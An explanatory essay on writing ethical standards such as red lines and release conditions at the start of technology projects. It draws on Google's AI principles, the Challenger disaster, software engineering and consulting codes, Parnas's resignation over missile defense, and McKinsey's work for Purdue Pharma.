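# Setting ethical standards at the start of a technology project

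## What it means to set standards before the work begins

An advance standard is a written statement of what a project will not do or what requirements it must meet. The people responsible for the project agree on it before work starts. Engineers, consultants and technology companies use such statements to settle ethical questions while the answers are still easy to act on. An advance standard can be one sentence in a team's planning notes, a clause in a contract or a published company policy. Google's 2018 list of artificial intelligence (AI) uses it would not pursue is among the best known.

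Suppose a firm builds scheduling software for warehouses, and eight months into the project its largest customer asks for a feature that logs each worker's location around the clock. An engineer tells the product manager that this is wrong. The manager asks why, since the law allows it, the workers' phones already collect the data, and the customer will pay. Whatever the engineer replies, the discussion is now about the engineer's conscience, and colleagues who feel less strongly have no particular reason to defer to it.

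Now suppose that in the first week the whole team signed a page that included the line "We do not record a worker's location outside paid hours." The manager may still want the feature, but the team only has to settle whether it records location outside paid hours, and it clearly does. The team can limit the feature to working hours or drop it. If leadership wants the original version anyway, someone has to order an override under their own name. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a finding that the project does not meet a standard.

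### Red lines, release conditions and what they are for

The line about paid hours is a red line, an advance standard that rules out a use or feature whatever its benefits. The manager therefore can't reopen the question by showing how much the customer would pay. A release condition is more permissive. It allows release only if the product passes a stated test, for instance if an outside tester confirms that the software deletes location records after thirty days. The team decides later whether to release the product, but agrees in advance on the evidence that will settle the decision.

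Ethical standards set before a project begins are policies that an organization writes for its own work. They differ from a professional code, the rules of conduct that a professional body issues for its members or a whole occupation. Vallor and Green argue in *Best Ethical Practices in Technology* that no single code can fit every context, so organizations should write policies adapted to their own activities.

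The signed page helped the engineer in two ways that are easy to confuse. It made the harm recognizable as a breach, so people could see that something had gone wrong even if they didn't share the engineer's feelings. It also gave the engineer standing to contest the feature, because the objection now concerned the whole team.

Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, had a written standard to cite but much less means of contesting a breach of it. In August 2018 Poulson raised concerns with managers about Dragonfly, a censored search app for China that the news site The Intercept (2018) had just exposed. Google's AI principles excluded technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and Poulson believed that this covered Dragonfly. "We already wrote some down," Poulson said of Google's red lines, "but now we seem to be crossing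 those." The phrase "widely accepted principles" is broad enough to leave plenty of room for disagreement, but Poulson could at least say which commitment he thought Google was breaking. More than 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding an ombudsman and "clear and open processes", which suggests that they knew of no channel they trusted for contesting such decisions. Poulson resigned within weeks.

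For an objector to have real standing, the standards usually have to name a review body, a group that judges whether a project or contract meets them. They may also include a right to refuse, an agreement that people can decline work on ethical grounds without punishment.

### Four levels

People set advance standards at four levels, and the level largely determines who can change the text and who can hold anyone to it.

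An individual pledge binds only the person who signs it. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, promised to "neither participate in nor support" the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner recounts trying to get Dean to act on that promise. An employer can't amend a pledge, and it still applies when the signer changes jobs. But signers can directly withhold only their own work, so arguments about pledges tend to become arguments about resigning.

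A team document, like the warehouse team's page, covers one project. The team knows the product, so it can be specific in ways that a company's lawyers rarely can, but anyone above the team can override the document.

Company policy applies to every team, including people who never signed anything. According to a letter to Google from the Office of Senator Markey, Google published its 2018 principles after employees protested against one of its contracts, and the principles ruled out weapons, some kinds of surveillance and technologies likely to cause overall harm. But the leaders who adopt a policy can also rewrite it, and in February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance.

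The customer contract is the only one of the four that an outside party has agreed to, so neither side can change it alone. Firms usually set limits in it with a scope exclusion, a term stating what work the engagement doesn't cover. The warehouse firm could have excluded off-shift tracking this way if it had raised the matter before signing. If a contract permits work that the firm's own policy forbids, the contract will govern when the customer asks for that work.

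### Why the timing matters

Before the project starts, the warehouse firm has not yet sunk time or money into it. The firm can turn the customer away without laying anyone off, and leaving off-shift locations out of the database takes almost no time or money. Eight months later, other features may depend on those records, and the firm has probably hired people whose wages depend on the customer's payments.

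People also seem to think differently about a decision before they have to make it. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) applies a three-phase model to negotiators who mean to behave well but don't. In this model, the "should self" leads before a negotiation, and people predict their conduct from their values. During the negotiation, the "want self" takes over, and they ask what makes sense for them right now. Afterwards, the should self returns, and they remember behaving better than they did.

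Rees and colleagues cite an experiment in which negotiators who stood to win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who stood to win $1. In another, people facing a loss were more likely to lie than people facing a gain, but only under time pressure. A team that will lose its largest customer unless it agrees by Friday faces roughly the same conditions. These were bargaining studies, though, and Rees and colleagues are reinterpreting older results. The model gives a plausible reason why early decisions differ from late ones, but it doesn't establish whether writing the early ones down helps.

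Small steps are harder to resist than a single outrageous request, which at least gets noticed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for one way they accumulate, in which departures from a norm become routine in an organization until insiders no longer regard them as departures. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. *System Effects* explains why each decision to keep flying made sense to the people who made it. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less damage or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. When the damage kept recurring, they took the regularity as a sign that the machine was performing as predicted.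 In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after reasoning in much the same way about falling foam.

The case is uncomfortable for anyone who trusts procedure, because NASA had plenty of it. The agency's Flight Readiness Review was formal, adversarial and open to all, yet according to Vaughan, reviewers still approved the gradual drift toward greater risk. They relied on the project groups for their engineering analysis, and each finding that the damage was safe to fly with became the basis for the next assessment. Staff who had followed every rule were convinced that they had done everything possible. Reviewers who compare each risk with the last one they accepted can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one, so they need a standard that stays fixed as the project changes.

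According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching Challenger below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. Because the engineers proposed the limit on the eve of the launch, they had to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to do so. If 53°F had been a release condition for months, the people who wanted to fly would have needed data showing that a colder launch was safe. They might have flown anyway, but only by openly setting the condition aside.

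NASA's engineers could see the erosion and had learned to accept it. In ethical fading, people stop seeing that a decision has an ethical side at all. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, attribute this to self-deception, which lets people act in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their principles. They name four things that make it easier:

- euphemisms
- the slippery slope, where each choice resembles the last
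- errors about what caused a harm
- the limits of seeing a situation from one's own side

Rees and colleagues quote a trader who, like others in the business, knew that Bernard Madoff's steady returns were statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," the trader said.

Loukides (2018), in *Don't let your ethical judgement go to sleep*, imagines the same thing happening to software developers. A start-up has a clever face-recognition system but can't make money from tagging family snapshots, so it takes on advertisers and sells them some contact details. It then gets a lucrative chance to combine face recognition with other tracking tools in a dating app, which would be useful to stalkers. Another version could track protesters. Nobody in the story sets out to do harm. Loukides blames the outcome on a failure to ask questions along the way, largely because nobody had asked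 them at the beginning.

Loukides also cites Tenbrunsel and Messick's finding that codes of conduct have in some cases made no discernible difference to behavior. The same could be true of standards set before a project begins. People are likely to forget a page that they sign in the first week and then file away, so they need to see it again when they make decisions. Loukides proposes a checklist that makes a team consider the ethical questions at every stage.

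### The Collingridge dilemma

Everything so far favors deciding early, but that is also when people know least about what they are building. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. While a technology is young and people could still control it, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The warehouse team might foresee the misuse of location data but not that customers will use its shift records to choose whom to dismiss.

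The dilemma is real, but its starkest form overstates the difficulty. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. Regulators can plan for the known pollutants a novel engine emits without understanding the engine. Planning is harder, according to the article, when the mechanism of harm is newly identified, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. A lot of software, particularly general-purpose AI, seems to belong with these harder cases because customers work out its uses after delivery.

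A team can draw red lines around harms it already understands, such as covert tracking, because doing so takes little foresight. When the team cannot yet tell what the harm would be, a release condition works better because it delays the decision until there is something to test.

Genus and Stirling think the many writers who cite Collingridge neglect the remedies he proposed. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer choices whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He also wanted debate about a technology to continue after its adoption. By the same reasoning, a standard written in advance needs a date for its review and a rule for amending it. Vallor and Green likewise describe ethical practice as a continuing cycle in which practitioners observe outcomes, learn and update. If the three-phase model is right, a fixed date also helps because people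 reviewing the standard when no particular deal depends on the answer are closer to the frame of mind in which they wrote it.

The amendment rule should specify who may change a standard and how they must record the change. Without one, a team that revises a standard whenever it becomes inconvenient is repeating in writing what NASA did with its O-rings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a dated changelog that goes back to September 2023. The changelog lets outsiders see when a standard changed, but it doesn't prevent the company from weakening one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the February 2026 version dropped a commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready in time.

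### Fixed principles or case-by-case judgment

People disagree about how firmly a standard should hold between reviews. Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a military contract, defines a principle as a commitment that people make beforehand so that they cannot argue themselves out of it when breaking it looks worthwhile. Turner writes that a pledge is meant to bind people even when keeping it hurts them. Turner also objects that nobody can ever be caught violating a policy of deciding each case on its merits.

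Hassabis came to nearly the opposite conclusion. By Turner's account, he at first wanted safety guarantees that would not depend on trusting anyone, but later decided to build real trust instead and keep a seat "at the table" for when a safety issue arose. Turner replies that the seat produced no binding limits in the 2026 contract, but concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the February 2026 changes there, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

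In *Claude's Constitution*, a document about guiding an AI model rather than employees, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to rules, much as one trusts an experienced professional to work without a rigid checklist. They grant that rules are predictable and "make violations easier to identify", but object that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad outcomes when followed rigidly. They still keep a few absolute prohibitions, and they say firm rules make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

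Those conditions fit a supplier under pressure from a large customer fairly well. A customer who knows that the supplier decides case by case has good reason to keep asking, especially when the supplier is short of money. So even for people who prefer judgment to fixed rules, there is a good argument for a short list of red lines against grave harms that someone can be expected to pay for. The argument is much weaker for details such as how many days to keep location records, because a team that picked a number in its first week may well do better to reconsider it later.

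## What the codes of software engineering require

A team that wants a short list of red lines can start from the professional code that software engineers have had in published form since the late 1990s. The code came out of an attempt to make software engineering a profession. In May 1993 the governors of the IEEE Computer Society, the computing branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, set up a committee to plan this. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the other large society in the field, endorsed a similar commission the same year, and by January 1994 the two had a joint committee. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson (1997), in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, report that the committee wanted standard definitions, a required body of knowledge, curricula and ethical standards. They led the task force that wrote the ethical standards, and they published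 a draft, version 3.0, for comment. The task force recommended version 5.2 in 1998, and by 1999 the leaders of both societies had approved it unanimously.

The draft's first principle was that engineers should deliver the product on time, at reasonable cost and free of error, and its second concerned the public. Version 5.2 puts the public first, followed by client and employer, product, judgment, management, profession, colleagues and self. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, the announcement in the ACM's magazine, says professionals should consider their obligations in this order and calls the duty to the public "the final arbiter in all decisions".

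The reordering changed less than it seems to, because the draft already had a clause, number 2.07, against putting an employer's or client's interest ahead of the public's. Other edits probably matter more to someone with an objection. Under the draft, engineers had to report any suspected violation to the authorities, whereas under the final version they must first speak to the people involved. The task force also added a clause against punishing people who raise concerns. It put the words "as appropriate" in front of the detailed duties to the public, which someone could use to argue that a clause doesn't apply.

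### Early duties and late ones

Most of the duties that apply early in a project come under the product principle. Engineers should ensure "proper and achievable goals" for any project they work on or propose (3.02), and "identify, define, and address" the ethical issues it raises, along with the economic, cultural, legal and environmental ones (3.03). Managers must ensure that engineers are "informed of standards before being held to them" (5.02). This clause comes closest to requiring that standards be set in advance, but it only obliges managers to announce whatever standards exist. Engineers must also make sure that clients, employers and supervisors know of their commitment to the code and its consequences (6.09). The job interview would be the time to do this, though probably few people do.

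While the work is under way, an engineer's duties are mostly to report problems. Under clause 2.06 an engineer must "identify, document, collect evidence, and report" promptly to the client or employer if, in the engineer's opinion, a project is likely to fail, cost too much, violate intellectual property law "or otherwise to be problematic". The engineer's opinion is enough to trigger this duty. Clause 2.07 also requires engineers to report "significant issues of social concern". An engineer who writes a memo about such concerns during the project is doing what the profession expects, and can point this out to a manager who treats the memo as disloyalty.

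Under clause 1.03, engineers should approve software only with "a well-founded belief that it is safe", that it meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests, and that it does not diminish privacy or quality of life or harm the environment. This places the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the objectors. But the clause is too vague to serve as a release condition by itself. It does not specify the "appropriate tests", so somebody still has to choose them beforehand.

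Engineers must tell "appropriate persons or authorities" about "any actual or potential danger to the user, the public, or the environment" from the software (1.04). They must first raise significant violations of the code with the people involved, and go to the authorities once it is clear that consulting those people is "impossible, counter-productive, or dangerous" (6.12, 6.13).

Managers must not ask an engineer "to do anything inconsistent with this Code" (5.11) and must not "punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project" (5.12). These clauses come close to a right to refuse, but 5.12 covers only expressing concerns. An engineer who raises a concern, loses the argument and then declines to do the work has to show that the request itself broke the code.

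The engineer at the warehouse firm could cite several of these clauses, as well as 3.12, on software that respects "the privacy of those who will be affected". The product manager could reply that privacy has to be balanced against other things and that the clauses apply only "as appropriate". The line about paid hours leaves much less to argue about. The team has to set that limit itself, though the professional code can supply reasons for it.

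### Using the code to make a decision

The code "is not a simple ethical algorithm", according to its preamble. *The Public Is the Priority* (Gotterbarn and Miller, 2009) uses an invented case to show how an engineer might apply it. A company's most profitable product line is a radar that sees through walls at up to 100 meters, with 10-centimeter accuracy. The company gives the lead programmer a new assignment, a device that secretly shifts the radar's apparent target by several meters, so that users unknowingly aim at the wrong place. The company could then sell the radar to one side and the disrupter to its adversaries. It tells the programmer not to talk about the project, citing national security.

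Gotterbarn and Miller consider who could get hurt, which includes the people the radar targets and anyone in the path of a misdirected weapon. They then identify a conflict between loyalty to the employer and the duty to report dangers. The order of the principles puts the public first, but the programmer still has a duty to the employer and so should first try everything inside the company, by consulting managers, getting a second opinion from an ethics adviser or a lawyer, and conferring with executives. If the company still insists, the programmer should raise the problem outside it under clauses 6.12 and 6.13.

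Gotterbarn and Miller call this decision "straightforward", while admitting that the personal consequences "might be catastrophic". It seems less straightforward than that, because the disrupter might save the people whom the radar would have exposed, or it might move the danger to their neighbors. Ranking the public first doesn't help much when members of the public are on both sides. Gotterbarn and Miller also don't say which authority someone should take a secret military project to. The code is more useful here for the sequence of steps, and for establishing that loyalty to the company isn't enough to settle the question.

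The programmer's difficulty comes partly from timing. The programmer also led the programming of the original radar, and could have asked then whether the company would ever sell a countermeasure to its customers' enemies. A written answer would have settled most of what the programmer now has to weigh.

Gotterbarn and Miller describe a real radiotherapy case in which nobody at the software company seems to have noticed anything to object to. In August 2000, technicians at the National Oncology Institute in Panama City modified the system that calculated radiation treatments. By late March 2001, 28 patients had received too much radiation, and the change contributed to 17 deaths. The software accepted data in several ways but checked its validity for only some of them. It produced a treatment plan either way, and plans based on unchecked data looked identical to those based on checked data.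 The manufacturer had disclaimed responsibility and left users to validate the results.

Gotterbarn and Miller reject that defense. The software apparently contained algorithms that could have caught the dangerous plans, and its developers should have known about the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose overdoses killed or seriously injured six patients in 1985 and 1986. A release condition that the software must never produce an unchecked plan would presumably have required little effort at the start.

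*A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, a 2008 article, disputes that engineers' duties reach this far and defends programmers against what it describes as vague and impossible ideals. It argues that nobody has the authority to impose their own version of society's needs, and that broad talk of responsibility confuses efficient engineering with moral engineering. Gotterbarn and Miller "emphatically disagree" that software failures are merely technical. They were writing about a Qantas jet that pitched into a dive in October 2008, injuring 51 people, after its flight-control computers acted on false sensor readings. The critique has some force against phrases such as "the public good" but very little in a case like a missing safety check in radiotherapy software, where nobody disputes what the patients need.

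### David Parnas and missile defense

More than a decade before the societies approved the code, the computer scientist David Parnas did roughly what it would later require. In March 1983 President Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), depended on software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. In *SDI* (1988), subtitled "A Violation of Professional Responsibility", Parnas recalls that the program's office asked him in May 1985 to join an advisory panel on its computing problems, at $1,000 a day. He resigned from the panel on June 28.

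Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, quotes Parnas's resignation letter. Parnas wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to reply to the president that "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that". He added, "The President and the public should know that." He later summed up professionals' duties as taking responsibility for their own actions, not ignoring ethical standards and making sure that they are solving a real problem. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons development in general, so the letter was hard to dismiss as politics.

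Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, set out the technical argument in eight short essays. In an analog device, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can use mathematics to rule out surprises. Software has an enormous number of separate states with little repetition among them, so the same mathematics does not apply, and nobody can test every state. Programs become reliable as people use them and fix the errors they find. Parnas mentions programmers who traveled to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

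Missile defense would have removed that remedy. The enemy would choose the warheads and decoys and could change them on the day of battle. Enemy action would also determine which parts of the computer network still worked. Nobody could test the system realistically beforehand, and an attack might last only 30 minutes, leaving no time for repairs. Parnas concluded that the builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded. Clause 1.03 would later set almost exactly this standard. Parnas had to show only that nobody could have a well-founded belief that the system would work, not that it would fail.

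Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. But he said the office had asked the panel to explore new ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, others thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, was "not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible".

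*Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) describes a Senate hearing that December at which Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories objected that some critics were demanding perfect software. Buchsbaum said the telephone network was more reliable than its individual components. Parnas answered that people had used the network extensively, and that it did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

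Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, compares Parnas's argument with Seitz's claim, made in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a hierarchical design would make the software manageable. Bowyer summarizes the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. That seems right on the technical question, but Bowyer also points out that a government might want even an unreliable system if it deters an enemy. Whether to pay for such a system is a political decision, and the people who make it first need to hear from engineers that nobody has grounds to trust the software.

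Parnas objected when design work had barely begun, but the United States went on funding missile defense. Bowyer cites a 2001 estimate of $100 billion in total spending. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, said that he had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately after resigning and was surprised that he had not.

Parnas, though, was a university professor giving up an advisory post. Richard Ruquist resigned from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could freely criticize the program, and he writes in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that the decision "profoundly affected me, my family, and my career". Most engineers who might want to cite a code are closer to Ruquist's position than to Parnas's.

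### No license to lose

The ACM also has its own code, which it revised in 2018. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) quotes its preamble, which addresses all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". Both codes make the public good central. The 1999 code covers only people who claim or aspire to be software engineers, and it goes into more detail about parts of a software project such as specifications, cost estimates and maintenance.

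The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but the expelled member can go on working as a programmer. Regulators examine and license doctors and lawyers, and can take the license away. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society are technical societies without that power. Parnas (1994) observed in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers* that people often enter the field with neither an engineering education nor professional registration. Parnas later wrote that software development had a body of knowledge but no appropriate licensing system. Some software engineers hold engineering licenses, which a regulator could revoke, but most programmers need no license.

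The employer is not a party to the code, which probably matters more to an objector. A company that has never adopted the code has not promised to follow it, and clause 5.12 does little for an engineer whose manager has never heard of it. Dismissed employees have sometimes cited professional codes in court, but the task force did not write this one for that purpose. Gotterbarn and colleagues wrote in 1997 that codes "are not legislation" and are not meant to encourage litigation.

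Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes are too general to guide anybody, an objection that would stand even if someone could enforce them. As a result, they say, engineers pick the values that suit them, grow indifferent, look to the code only after the fact or rely on gut feeling. They prefer to have development teams deliberate about ethics as part of their work. They also note that developers usually join late. In their example of a robot that cares for elderly people, society decides whether such robots are acceptable, management decides whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. The developers are left with questions such as whether the robot needs to store its video. A professional code for engineers therefore tends to reach people who have little say in whether a project should exist.

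Defenders of codes mostly don't claim that they work like law. The philosopher Michael Davis, whom Gogoll and colleagues quote, considers a code central to advising engineers, judging their conduct and understanding engineering as a profession. The task force meant its code to educate newcomers and the public. Bowyer built a course module in which students judge the Parnas case against several of the code's clauses. It's unclear how much difference such teaching makes, because in an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, telling participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their decisions.

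The other part of the defense is that a code gives people a shared public text. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on changing how anyone thinks in private. According to the preamble, the code is a foundation "to which individuals within teams and the team as a whole can appeal". An engineer who cites clause 1.03 is citing words that two professional societies approved before the dispute began and that the manager can look up. Those words carry less weight than a page the manager signed, but a company can give them similar weight by adopting the code, as Gotterbarn and Miller say many have. The company has then made its own promise not to punish people for raising ethical concerns, and an employee can cite that promise to a manager who has no interest in what professional societies think.

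## How consultants settle terms and turn down work

Independent consultants negotiate the work with the client before it starts, which gives them a natural time to state their limits, when no one has yet done anything to object to. They don't have to appeal to a code that the client may never have accepted. Turning down a job during the negotiation is an ordinary business decision, whereas an employee who wants to avoid the same work may have to resign.

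Baranov and Weatherburn, in *From advisor to infrastructure*, find that consultants and clients have considered the ethics of consulting for more than a century, though usually only after a scandal. McKinsey, a management consulting firm founded in 1926, traces its professional values to the 1930s.

### Agreeing on what the work excludes

The Institute of Management Consultants USA (IMC USA) is a professional association that certifies consultants. Its members pledge in writing to follow a 15-clause code. Under clause 4.0, they must reach a mutual understanding with the client about objectives, scope, work plan and fees before accepting any engagement. *Understanding the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (Jacobsen, Shays and colleagues, 2005), the institute's guide to interpreting the code, adds that the client should understand "what is excluded from the scope, as well as what is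 included". It advises consultants not to begin until the client has accepted the terms.

Most scope exclusions exist to protect the consultant's fee, but they can protect other people too. In one of the guide's cases, which are all fictitious or heavily altered, Jackie Brown is finishing a database for a county's school-based social services. The county asks Brown to extend it to child protection and foster care, starting immediately. Brown's contract has a change-order clause, so Brown prices the addition and waits for the county to sign before starting it. Brown is thinking about payment, but the new records would be far more sensitive than the old ones, and the same pause would allow Brown to ask who will see them. With a clause like this, the warehouse software firm could have treated round-the-clock tracking as a new job and declined it.

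Another consultant in the guide, Moe Newby, signs a fixed-price contract without a change-order clause and discovers a week later that the client wants a much larger job. A colleague says Newby has to deliver what the contract promised unless the client agrees to adjust it. Newby loses only time and money, but a software firm that promised "workforce monitoring" in equally loose terms might owe the customer the tracking feature.

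Jacobsen and colleagues consider it good practice to put most of these terms in writing, but not an ethical requirement if the client fully understands them. An unwritten understanding may be enough for a short job between two people who both remember what they agreed. It is a poor basis for an objection eight months later, when they may have left.

### Refusing, withdrawing and going over the client's head

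The code contains little about harmful work. Clause 7.0 commits members to offer to withdraw when they believe their objectivity or integrity may be impaired. The guide sets a stricter standard, under which consultants should refuse assignments that are "illegal or morally wrong" and withdraw from any that turn out to be unlawful or "socially detrimental". They may still work for a client that is harming society if the work is meant to improve the client's conduct.

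That exception is easy to abuse, as the guide's case of Tom Baker shows. A cement company hires Baker, an air-quality expert, supposedly to help its plants meet federal limits. For nearly a year, it rejects Baker's suggestions as too expensive or bad for production. Baker comes to suspect that the company hired an expert mainly to keep inspectors away, and resigns in a letter to the chairman of the board. The guide describes the assignment as "loosely defined", which probably explains why Baker took so long to leave. If the contract had specified the first changes the company would make and a deadline for them, Baker could have recognized the problem within a few months.

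A manufacturer's board hires the consultant Kyle Whitehead to study its top management. As the study nears its end, the company's president dictates the findings and offers another $5,000. Whitehead gives the president a choice. Whitehead can finish the unbiased study the board ordered, at the agreed price, or go to the chairman, offer to withdraw and find a replacement. Whitehead doesn't have to persuade the president that dictating the findings is wrong, because the board has already agreed to an unbiased study.

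Ted Blake, who runs a marketing firm, turns down a very profitable tobacco contract without claiming that smoking is immoral. Blake tells the client that discomfort with the product would probably make the work less impartial, which would be unfair to both of them. This graceful refusal spares Blake an argument about ethics, but it doesn't help the next consultant the company calls, or an employee of Blake's firm who has qualms about a different client.

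In the guide, the consultant's ultimate client is the organization, and the manager who signed the contract only represents it. A consultant who discovers wrongdoing should therefore tell that manager first but, if the manager is involved, go to the next level and keep going up until someone takes responsibility. For crimes, this may mean going to the government. In the guide's example, Klaus Braun finds that a company is booking customers' verbal promises as sales, with the tacit approval of its chief operating officer. Braun goes to the chief executive and is ready to go to the board next. The chief executive seems more annoyed by the visit than by the accounting, but eventually signs a memo ending the practice.

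Consultants should also warn clients that confidentiality does not cover crimes the consultants come across. A client who has heard this at the start has less reason to feel betrayed if a consultant later reports a crime.

The code's clause on reporting wrongdoing, 11.0, begins "If within the scope of my engagement", so a narrow scope can also excuse a consultant from speaking up. The guide quotes a version of clause 1.0 that places "public welfare", along with the client's interests, above other interests, but those words are missing from the text that IMC USA now publishes. A consultant who wants to cite a duty to outsiders will find most of the useful language in the guide.

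IMC USA can discipline only its members and the consultants it certifies. Bill Goldman, another of the guide's consultants, gets around this by contract. Goldman hires other independents for jobs too big for one person, attaches the code to every subcontract, and makes following it a condition of joining the team. When one candidate says the requirement makes them uneasy, Goldman wishes them luck and tears up the agreement. This extends the code to people who never joined the institute, but it works because Goldman controls the work they want, and Goldman has no such leverage over the client.

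### The 2026 code on AI

In May 2026, the International Council of Management Consulting Institutes (ICMCI), the global body behind the Certified Management Consultant designation, adopted its *Code of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Management Consulting Profession* (2026). Individual consultants who hold the designation must follow the code's principles. They must review AI output before relying on it, check its facts and calculations, and tell clients when AI materially contributes to the advice. They must keep confidential data out of tools whose providers might reuse or expose it, unless there are safeguards against this. They must not deploy AI in ways that "foreseeably produce discriminatory, harmful or materially misleading outcomes".

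Under the code, firms are only expected to align their policies with it, in proportion to their size and risks, and encouraged to cooperate with disciplinary reviews. Penalties for serious or repeated violations include retraining, loss of the designation and expulsion from a member institute, and they mostly apply to individuals. An employee could lose the designation for following a firm's careless practice, while the firm might face no penalty from ICMCI.

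If a client's instructions about AI look harmful, the consultant should raise the concern promptly and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The consultant should then, "if necessary, consider whether continued participation" fits their professional obligations. This is a weaker standard than the American guide's, under which the consultant would withdraw from socially detrimental work.

ICMCI is firmer about consultants who advise on a client's own AI systems. If the consultant cannot adequately address a serious ethical risk, they should advise the client not to proceed, even if this means losing business. If the client goes ahead anyway, the consultant should record the decision and the client's reasons, and consider a formal written reservation. Such a record would make it much harder to deny later that the client overrode the advice. But it stays in the consultant's files, so the people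 affected by the system are unlikely to see it without a lawsuit or an inquiry.

ICMCI also encourages firms to cover AI in their engagement letters, including any agreed restrictions on tools or data. This may be the code's most practical advice for a consultant worried about misuse, because the client has to agree to the restrictions before work starts.

### McKinsey and Purdue Pharma

The natural time for a consultant to refuse work is before agreeing to a new project, and McKinsey had 75 such opportunities with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the addictive opioid painkiller OxyContin. According to the facts McKinsey accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), the two companies signed a master contract in 2004, and then a separate statement of objectives and deliverables for each project. Purdue paid McKinsey about $93.5 million for the 75 engagements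 through 2019.

McKinsey also had warnings about Purdue. In December 2003 congressional auditors reported that Purdue's overly aggressive marketing had worsened OxyContin abuse. Two months later, McKinsey sent Purdue a proposal whose priorities included "driving OxyContin performance". In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing the drug as less addictive than other pain medications, and three executives pleaded guilty to related charges. Those executives had offices near the conference room where McKinsey's consultants worked during engagements. McKinsey's partners stayed in close contact with Purdue, and one wrote to colleagues that June about an introduction to the new chief executive.

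In May 2009 Purdue hired McKinsey to "help protect, defend and accelerate OxyContin performance". A Purdue executive told the consultants that he wanted sales and marketing recommendations "regardless of what we think legal may or may not say", and that the necessary conversations with lawyers would take place "at the appropriate time". In 2013 and 2014 McKinsey worked out which prescribers Purdue's sales force should visit to generate the most additional prescriptions. Some of them were already writing 25 times as many prescriptions as their peers. The sales calls led to unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions, and people often diverted the drugs to illegitimate uses.

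McKinsey's contracts defined their scope quite carefully. For the 2009 project, they specified messages to win over "fence sitters" and protect OxyContin's market share. A scope clause limits harm only if someone uses the negotiation to ask whether to do the work at all, and McKinsey's partners were evidently using it to win the next project.

### The 2019 policy and the 2024 agreement

McKinsey stopped work on opioid-specific business in 2019 and adopted a stricter policy on choosing clients. McKinsey requires its partners to assess every project on five dimensions, which the Justice Department agreement describes in more detail:

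- **Country:** the level of risk where the work takes place, including sanctions and export controls.
- **Institution:** the client's integrity and reputation, including past misconduct.
- **Topic:** whether McKinsey expects to make a real difference and is comfortable with others knowing about the work.
- **Individual:** concerns about the client's leaders and owners.
- **Operational considerations:** compliance with the law and McKinsey's policies, and undue risk to the firm or its staff.

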